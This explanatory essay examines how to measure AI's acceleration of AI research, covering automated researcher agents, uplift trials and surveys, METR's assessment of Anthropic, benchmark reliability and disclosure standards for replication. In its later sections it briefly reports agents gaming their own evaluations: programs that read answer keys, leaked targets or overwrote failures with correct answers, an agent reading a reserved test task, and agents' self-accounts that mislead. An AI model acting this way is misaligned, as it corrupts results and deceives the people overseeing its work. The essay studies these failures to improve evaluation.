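One of the clearest tests of methods found by agents comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The score was a normalised gain, where 0 is the weak model's performance and 1 is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, on data about which of two chat answers people prefer.

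The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on new tasks, judging maths answers and judging code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline for code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths and made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

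The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 in the original search. The test therefore provides no evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a useful signal from Sonnet 4 because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. They may be right, but the test changed the model, its size and the data all at once, so we can't tell from the result which mattered. The researchers also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they were found on.

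### Changes that carried over

Results were better in Anthropic's later study, in which teams of agents outscored 28 safety researchers at reducing bad behaviour in small models. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In another part of that study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so its solutions did not have to transfer from a smaller model. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Searching directly on a large model is practical when each attempt takes little compute, and the winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

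Karpathy's autoresearch is the best-known success. The agent searched on a depth-12 nanochat model, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026) reports that the changes also worked at depth 24. The 11% cut in training time was measured on the deeper model. Karpathy said in a Hacker News comment that a second round cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65, after he pointed the agent to the NanoGPT speedrun for ideas. The two rounds together gave a 1.22x speedup.

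nanochat's rules require an improvement to work at different depths, so transfer was part of the goal. But the 11% saving is for one model size. Without the saving at a depth of 12, readers can't tell whether the gain was already shrinking as models got deeper.

Chen, Ge and colleagues collected ideas from their ten-minute searches, gave them to an agent to build a better model, and trained the result for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.675 for the starting program with the same amount of data and 2.617 with the same amount of computing. The gain is 0.131 at equal data but only 0.073 at equal computing, because the new program does more computing per token. Even the smaller gain is large for this kind of work, and it persisted in a run six times as long as the searches.

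Improvements to an agent's own software can also carry over to other models. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its own harness, using the small model Gemini 3 Flash to decide which versions to keep. The final harness also helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, with a budget of $20 per run instead of $5. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the new harness, compared with 1,796 for Fable 5 with the old one. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of data-science competitions.

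Muon's human developers first used it in 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a small-scale contest. Moonshot AI later used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The company evidently thought Muon worth using, but its choice doesn't show how much time Muon saved. The choice is also somewhat at odds with the curves that Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted, which predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

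### A test of transfer

To find out whether a gain will last, an evaluator should first freeze the code and write down any rule that adjusts its settings to the size of the model. If the agent redesigns the method for the larger model, the evaluator is testing a new method.

The next step is to retune both methods with the same number of trials. Otherwise, either could be running with a learning rate that suits a much smaller model. Full tuning at the largest size may take too much compute. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned at 12 smaller combinations of model size and data, fitted a rule for how the best settings change, and used it to choose the settings for 1.2 billion parameters. They checked the rule with a full search for AdamW at that size, and the settings it chose gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

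The evaluator then trains both methods at two or three larger sizes, completing the training schedule each time. If the data grows in proportion to the model, the compute for a run rises with the square of the model's size, so models two, four and eight times as large as the proxy would need about 4, 16 and 64 times as much compute to train. Changing the size, the length of training and the task separately helps identify the cause of a failure.

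Noise becomes harder to deal with as models grow. If the gain halves and the noise stays the same, the evaluator needs four times as many runs to confirm it, and each run takes more compute. The largest size will often have only one or two seeds, so its speedup needs a wide uncertainty interval.

The result to report is the speedup at each model size and its trend. For the fastest optimizers, the speedup fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If it kept shrinking by the same ratio with each doubling of model size, it would disappear at about three billion parameters. But this forecast rests on only two points, and Moonshot's use of Muon at a trillion parameters is a reason to doubt it. A company planning to train a model with 100 billion parameters would need a measurement much closer to that size.

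## How much faster does AI make human researchers?

In most AI research, people still choose the questions, give agents instructions and check the results. Uplift is how much more work people get done, or how much faster they do it, with AI than without it or with an older model. Testing an agent alone can't measure uplift, because an hour of its work may save a researcher three hours or add an hour of checking.

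Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also misleading. Keen users may be faster workers anyway, and people tend to use AI for the tasks it does well. Evaluators avoid both problems by assigning AI at random, either to people or to tasks, and measuring time or output.

Such trials need many participants, because nobody can do the same task twice as if it were new, and people differ a lot in speed. Suppose individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two. Detecting a true speedup of 1.5 would then take about 36 people in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for training runs. At $150 an hour for an eight-hour task, the time of all 72 people would cost about $86,000.

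### A measured slowdown and an unreliable sequel

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to doubt self-reported speedups.

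METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

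Both intervals from the second trial include zero, but selection bias was a bigger problem. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, so the trial did not record those speedups.

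Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

The data miss some large gains because of refusals and withheld tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than its estimates. It can't say how much higher and considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

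### One fixed task and two models

Participants can't hold back tasks if everyone gets the same one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times (8/4.4).

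Everyone in the pilot had a capable model, so nobody had to go back to working without AI. But this means the 1.8 is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 makes them only 1.5 times as fast. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases.

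The 1.8 figure is a saving in active working time, and the saving in elapsed time could be larger or smaller. A small difference in the final result can also look like a large saving, as with TasteVal's compute multipliers. The pilot covers one task with a precise score, which is the kind of work that suits agents best. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports.

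The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a broader study, in which engineers would use each new model on about 50 tasks that take an hour on average with AI. The evaluator would compare their times with estimates of how long an unaided person would have taken in 2022. The post puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per model. This would compare working with AI to working without it, but the times without AI would be estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

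### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

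The respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about that result. METR also reviewed the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

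Anthropic has used staff surveys to assess how close its models are to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed one of these assessments, from February, and considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

In another Anthropic survey, from March 2026, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) takes this literally to mean that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff lost access to AI but did all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay's author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

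Scientists outside AI companies also report gains, but the size of the reported gain depends on the question they are asked. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours a week, work that used to take 40 hours now takes about 33, a speedup of about 1.2. In a pilot run by OpenAI, researchers estimated that their work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, 2026). The two studies covered different people using different tools, but they also asked different questions. Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI tends to produce bigger numbers, because people do different work once they have AI.

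### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks (the ones people did before they had AI), uplift on new tasks (the ones they do with it) and uplift in value (how much more their work is worth).

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and becomes eight times faster at it with AI. If the researcher still codes for 20 hours a week, they produce eight times as much code.

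- The uplift on old tasks is 1.78, as calculated earlier with Amdahl's law.
- The new week's work would have taken 20 + 20 × 8 = 180 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 180/40 = 4.5.

The gain in value is usually between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new ones. Some of the extra code wasn't worth writing by hand, such as an interactive dashboard for a small data set, which would have taken days and which the project didn't need much. METR compares this to measuring inflation, according to PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks*. People buy more of whatever gets cheaper, so the inflation rate depends on whether one prices the old shopping basket or the new one.

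METR's Thomas Kwa used a standard economic formula to estimate the gain in value at Anthropic. The eightfold increase is a real figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. In the formula that Kwa (2026) uses, called Cobb–Douglas,

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

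where β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. With β = 0.5 and no change in the other work, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the output.

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code were of limited use, researchers would have moved their time from coding to other things, and coding would have to be more than 20 times as fast to explain the eightfold increase. The time they freed would then raise their output anyway.

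The weaker assumption is that a line of code is as useful as it was before. Developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI, perhaps for the same functionality. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in code is really a 4.4-fold increase in output, and the uplift is about 2. Kwa also assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful, but some may write extra code because it has become fun. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

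### From a faster task to a faster laboratory

By Amdahl's law, if 40% of a project's work becomes five times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47

times faster.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human. If that 26% needed no human time, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining 74% would increase the speedup, and time spent on supervision would reduce it.

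The work left to researchers can also grow. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that AI output needed substantial checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

In an AI laboratory, computing is another limit, because faster researchers don't make a training run any shorter. Kwa cites a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

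speed of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

If computing stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes the whole laboratory 1.77 times as fast. Doubling its speed would require an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are guesses, but some rule of this kind helps explain why one company can report such different numbers. These are figures for Anthropic from the first half of 2026:

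| What the number measures | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed of some training code after Mythos Preview had optimised it | about 52 |
| Code contributed per person | 8 |
| Staff's own estimate of their output (median) | 4 |
| Researcher output, as Kwa infers it from the amount of code | about 2.5 |
| Overall pace of AI progress, according to Anthropic | "well short" of 2 |

The 52 comes from an internal test that Anthropic gives to each new model, and Tom's Hardware reports that the result a year earlier was about 3.

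### OpenAI's success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Converting an agent's success rate into a speedup requires knowing how much time its failures waste. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start over whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, a negligible speedup of 1.07. Doubling the success rate to 46% reduces the average to 2.12 hours, a useful speedup of 1.42.

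OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and this alone can raise the average success rate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers switched from delegating equal numbers of both to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The human times are also estimates.

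The report's other measures are less direct measures of research output. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, an uplift of 1.67. The question is unusual, but it is about the value to a whole team, so it may be more informative than asking individuals how much faster they feel.

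### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has come closest to measuring a whole laboratory's speed from the outside. Its staff examined Anthropic for eleven weeks, with effort equal to about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model usage.

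METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval doesn't cover every choice METR had to make. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

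This is the speed of progress from all causes. To find AI's share, METR had to consider what else had changed, especially computing. By Greenblatt's rule, tripling a laboratory's computing would raise its speed by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. That could explain most of the acceleration, but only if computing grew faster than before or became more useful. Computing was already growing before October 2025, and some growth may be needed just to keep the pace steady, since progress may get harder as the easy ideas run out.

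METR thought that factors besides AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR reached the 80% figure by weighing internal evidence, since it had no comparison group that worked without AI.

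Readers can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it might not settle the question.

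Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording was more cautious. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be statistically meaningful, but the wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning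 threshold.

### Can benchmark trends show how fast research is going?

There is a good case for using trends in model scores. The goal of the research is better models, so these trends already include the effect of every bottleneck, from slow training runs to time wasted on dashboards. They also don't depend on people's memories or on the value of a line of code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that outsiders underestimate the acceleration because they see only released models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The public models' scores could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. Mowshowitz also notes that the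 result surprised people who had studied the question, including some at METR. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The most serious objection is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose results a computer can check, and these are the tasks on which companies can most easily train their models. If a company got better at this kind of training, its scores would rise faster even if the rest of its research did not speed up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models for METR on a wider range of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing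 what to study next is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

A benchmark index also has no natural unit, so ten points gained this year may have taken more or less research than ten points gained in 2024. The trend understates how much more research a laboratory is doing if each point gets harder to gain, and overstates it if a new training method makes a whole group of benchmarks easy at once.

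The ratio of 1.9 is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on checkable tasks, and weaker evidence that its research as a whole has sped up by the same amount. How much of the speedup is due to AI is even less certain. A company could test this directly by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and comparing their progress. Because teams share code and results, the other teams would get some of the benefit, so the comparison would probably understate the gain.

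## What must a report contain for others to check the gain?

METR could interview Anthropic's staff and read internal records, but most people who hear of a speedup have only an announcement, sometimes with a paper or code. They may want to rerun the agent's final code, repeat its search, or test the finding in a new setting. People call all three "replication", but each needs different material.

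| Check | What it needs | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the final code | The code, its data and settings, and the same kind of machine | The result is real under the reported conditions |
| Repeat the agent's search | The same model and scaffold, starting code, instructions and budget | The agent can find such a gain again, and after many repeats, how often |
| Test the finding in a new setting | The code or an exact description of the method, plus new data, machines or model sizes | The gain does not depend on the original conditions |

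A gain can pass one check and fail another: a program that has memorised its test questions passes every rerun.

*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, provides enough material for anyone to verify its solutions without running the agent. For every published result, a public archive holds the solution, the program that verifies it, the agents' instructions and their search code. It also holds checksums, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file, so that people can confirm they have the right version. But a repeated search would produce different proposals, and the developers report only one sequence of sessions per problem, so readers learn little about how often the agent would find these solutions.

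Code that runs without an error may still fail to reproduce a study. *Beyond Execution* (2026) sets four requirements. The code must implement the method in the paper, the data and baselines must stay relevant to the original experiment, the experiment must test the main claim with the available computing power, and the results must be valid evidence for or against that claim. If an agent runs short of computing power and substitutes a much smaller dataset, its script may finish normally without testing the claim.

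Repeating the search can reveal conditions that nobody had thought to report. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested two methods in which an agent keeps notes on a series of tasks to help with later ones. They ran each method several times and shuffled the tasks. They found that self-improvement could amplify the noise already in the scores, and that the gains depended heavily on task order. Earlier studies had often used a default order that happened to work as a curriculum.

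Checking a claim that an agent has become better at making improvements requires running the earlier and later versions from the same starting program with the same budget. Otherwise, the later version may do better only because its starting program was easier to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 26 studies that made this claim, only four of which had run the comparison. In one of those four, the later version added 7.2 points to a system's score and the earlier version added 4.9.

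### Reference patches on other machines

A new setting can simply be another computer. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) tested how reliable three benchmarks remain when the computer changes. In these benchmarks, an agent has to speed up part of a real software project. The benchmark compares its work with a reference patch, an existing improvement to the same code.

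Chen, Sun and colleagues ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors of different ages. The table counts the patches that passed in all 12 runs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code | Valid by the benchmark's own rule | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | 54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | 0.03% |
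| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | 56% |

GSO normally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%, and SWE-fficiency requires a time saving of more than twice the standard deviation of the timings. Six tasks, four in GSO and two in SWE-Perf, didn't give usable results on every machine, for reasons such as missing software or an unsupported processor instruction.

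GSO's low count is less alarming than it looks because its typical patch more than halves the running time, a real improvement even if one test falls below 1.2 on one machine. Passing 12 times is also a strict standard. If the runs were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, because its typical gain was only 0.03%, even though its timings were the least noisy of the three. That figure is a cautious estimate that counts only the gain the timings support, so the plain difference may be larger. An agent that only matches a patch with so small a gain has shown almost nothing about its ability to speed up code.

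The scoring rule matters too. Eight agents had entries on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two leaderboards disagree about the order of nine of the 28 possible pairs. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent at least matches the reference patch. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup and takes the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. The lowest ratio it allows is 0.001. If an agent matched the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks and failed completely on one, its score would be

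498 / (497 + 1/0.001) = 0.33

instead of 1. In the actual entries, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. Chen and colleagues could calculate this because the agents' results on each task were public. SWE-Perf had released no comparable data, so outsiders could not check its ranking in the same way.

### Checking 936 studies written by agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, working in 35 laboratories run by humans, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

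Such a ledger can confirm that a paper's "91.7%" matches the number in the file, but not that the experiment was sound. When the journal's review panel ran out of credit for model usage, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

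Reviewers who saw only the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions mentioned the limitation.

A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Major criticisms were more likely to overturn a conclusion, but only running the code could show which ones did. These figures count criticisms, so they don't mean that half of the studies were wrong.

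Running the code doesn't settle what a result means. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, a service's usage limits caused thousands of errors, which agents plotted as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger can't reveal that kind of mistake, because the numbers on the graph match those in the files.

*ARIS* (2026), a system for automated research, combines both kinds of check. One stage looks for unsound evaluations, such as tests whose "correct" answers came from a model. In a later stage, a reviewing agent compares each claim in the paper with the raw output and labels it, for example, as an exact match, a wrong number or unsupported. *ARIS* recommends using a reviewer from a different model family, which makes sense because many agents in the 936-study experiment ran on related models and had the same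 blind spots.

### What papers leave out

Arce audited 41 papers on self-improving agents in 2026 and found that most "fail two or more evaluation traps", according to the audit's title. Hu and Tang cite the audit as evidence that such papers often omit the controls needed to show a gain is real.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how common particular omissions are. They examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement:

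| Safeguard | Studies that did not report it |
|---|---|
| A control run in which the feedback or the changes can't help | 81% |
| Two or more repeats of the whole search, with independent tests of the results | 78% |
| A comparison at a matched budget | 63% |
| A measure of uncertainty for the main result | 49% |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 40% |

More studies probably lacked a held-out test than the last item indicates, because an AI assistant did most of the classification and credited too many studies with one. In a random sample that human readers checked, 55% of the studies lacked a held-out test. However, researchers may have run checks they didn't report, and a study without these safeguards can still have found a real gain.

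Benchmark papers also leave out information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) examined eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older kinds of test. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. This was a small pilot with one auditor, but others can easily confirm that the costs are missing.

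### What to disclose

A report should include these items:

- The baseline and its tuning. Readers need the old code and the number of trials spent on tuning it. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a better method from a setting that nobody had adjusted.
- All attempts, including failures. The more changes an agent tries, the better the luckiest one looks.
- Seeds and intervals. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, researchers tested 23 winning candidates again. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.
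- Selection and held-out scores. A large difference between the two suggests that much of the apparent gain came from luck or from fitting the selection set. Hu and Tang recommend giving the held-out score with its standard error. The report should also explain how the developers chose the final version.
- Computing and cost. In *RSIGym* (2026), an agent spent 11 hours 29 minutes and $468.99 trying to improve a model, and the score fell from 10.5% to 7.9%. A total that covers only successful runs hides costs like these.
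- Human interventions. People may have done part of the work that the report credits to the agent. In a robotics study in the same census, they repaired the agent's harness about twice for every change it accepted.
- Model and scaffold versions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Omokage*, point out that a result belongs to the combination of model and harness. A new version of either can change it. The instructions and the order of tasks belong here too.
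- Internet and file access. The agent may have found the answer instead of working it out. An audit in *RSI-Opt* (2026), which describes agents that improve model training, found that one agent had read the description of a task reserved for the final test.
- Code and logs. In the *Omokage* study, 28 GPU programs passed the automatic tests but failed after another agent looked for bugs and ran the code again. Logs matter because an agent's own account can mislead, as the write-ups in InnovationEval and the misattributed gains in Fulcrum's audit did.

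The number of attempts also gives readers a quick test of claims like "our agent found 20 improvements". Suppose that none of the changes has any effect and the scores differ only by luck. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new record, and so on. If an agent tries N changes and keeps every new record, it will keep an average of

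1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

useless changes. This is 4.2 for 99 attempts and 6.5 for 1,000. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, whereas luck alone would produce about six under this rule. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all 20, but readers can only work this out if they know about the other 680.

### Rewriting a headline

Take an invented headline: "Our agent made training 30% faster overnight." It could mean a speedup of 1.30, or 30% less time, which is a speedup of 1.43. It gives no baseline or target, and "overnight" could mean one GPU or a thousand. With invented details, a claim that others could check might look like this:

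> Our agent cut the time needed to train a 500-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.00 from 10.0 hours to 7.7 on eight H100 GPUs. This is a speedup of 1.30 (95% interval 1.24 to 1.36, five new seeds per version). The baseline is our production code, which we first retuned with 40 trials. The agent used the 3 November release of model A in version 2.1 of scaffold B, without internet access. It tested 240 changes in 20-minute runs on one GPU each and kept 14. The search took 11 hours, 80 GPU-hours and $300 in model fees, and an engineer restarted it twice. We chose the final version on one set of texts, where its speedup was 1.34, and measured the 1.30 speedup on another. We ran the search only once and have not tested larger models. The code, all 240 results and the agent's logs are public.

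This is too long for a headline, but "Agent cuts training time for our small model from 10 hours to 7.7" would fit and gives both times.

Stating that the search ran only once limits the claim to this program, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend when repeating the search isn't feasible.

In this example, confirming the gain with five full runs of each version takes 5 × 8 × (10 + 7.7) = 708 GPU-hours, almost nine times as much as the search.

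### Withdrawn models, expensive repeats and secret methods

Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat a search that used it, even if the report is complete. They can still rerun the final code and test it in new settings. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy. Most experiments in the 936-study project used open models with up to 14 billion parameters, so outsiders can rerun those experiments. But about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so repeating their research depends on Anthropic keeping those models available.

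Money and compute limit how many times anyone can repeat a search, and a few repeats leave the success rate uncertain. If an agent succeeds in two searches out of two, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 16% to 100%. Five successes out of five raise the lower end only to 48%. Ten repeats of the *RSIGym* run would cost about $4,700, which many research groups could afford. Ten repeats of one agent's attempt at InnovationEval would take 30,000 GPU-hours. Developers could save money and compute by repeating a smaller version of the search many times, though its success rate might not carry over to the full version.

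Secrecy is harder to overcome, since a training method may be valuable to a company because competitors don't have it. Even when a company shares its logs, they may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Code, Antigravity (Google's coding agent) and Codex do not release the models' reasoning.

### What can an outside assessor establish?

An assessor who agrees to keep a company's secrets can do some of these checks on the public's behalf. The access the company gives determines what the assessor can establish.

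An assessor who has only the written report can check the arithmetic and whether the evidence matches the claim. The text-only reviewers' experience suggests that these checks aren't enough to find hidden flaws.

With access to the old and new code, the assessor can time both on inputs the company didn't choose. This can confirm a speedup without making the method public. The company could also publish a checksum of the secret code when it announces the result. If the assessor's copy has the same checksum, the company hasn't changed the code since the announcement.

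Logs let an assessor count attempts, look for human help and search for leaked answers, but they can't prove that nothing went wrong. The *RSI-Opt* audit scanned almost 20,000 tool calls, but the paper acknowledges that such logs don't show everything imported code might have read. An assessor also needs a way to confirm that the company has handed over all its logs, for example by comparing them with its computing bills.

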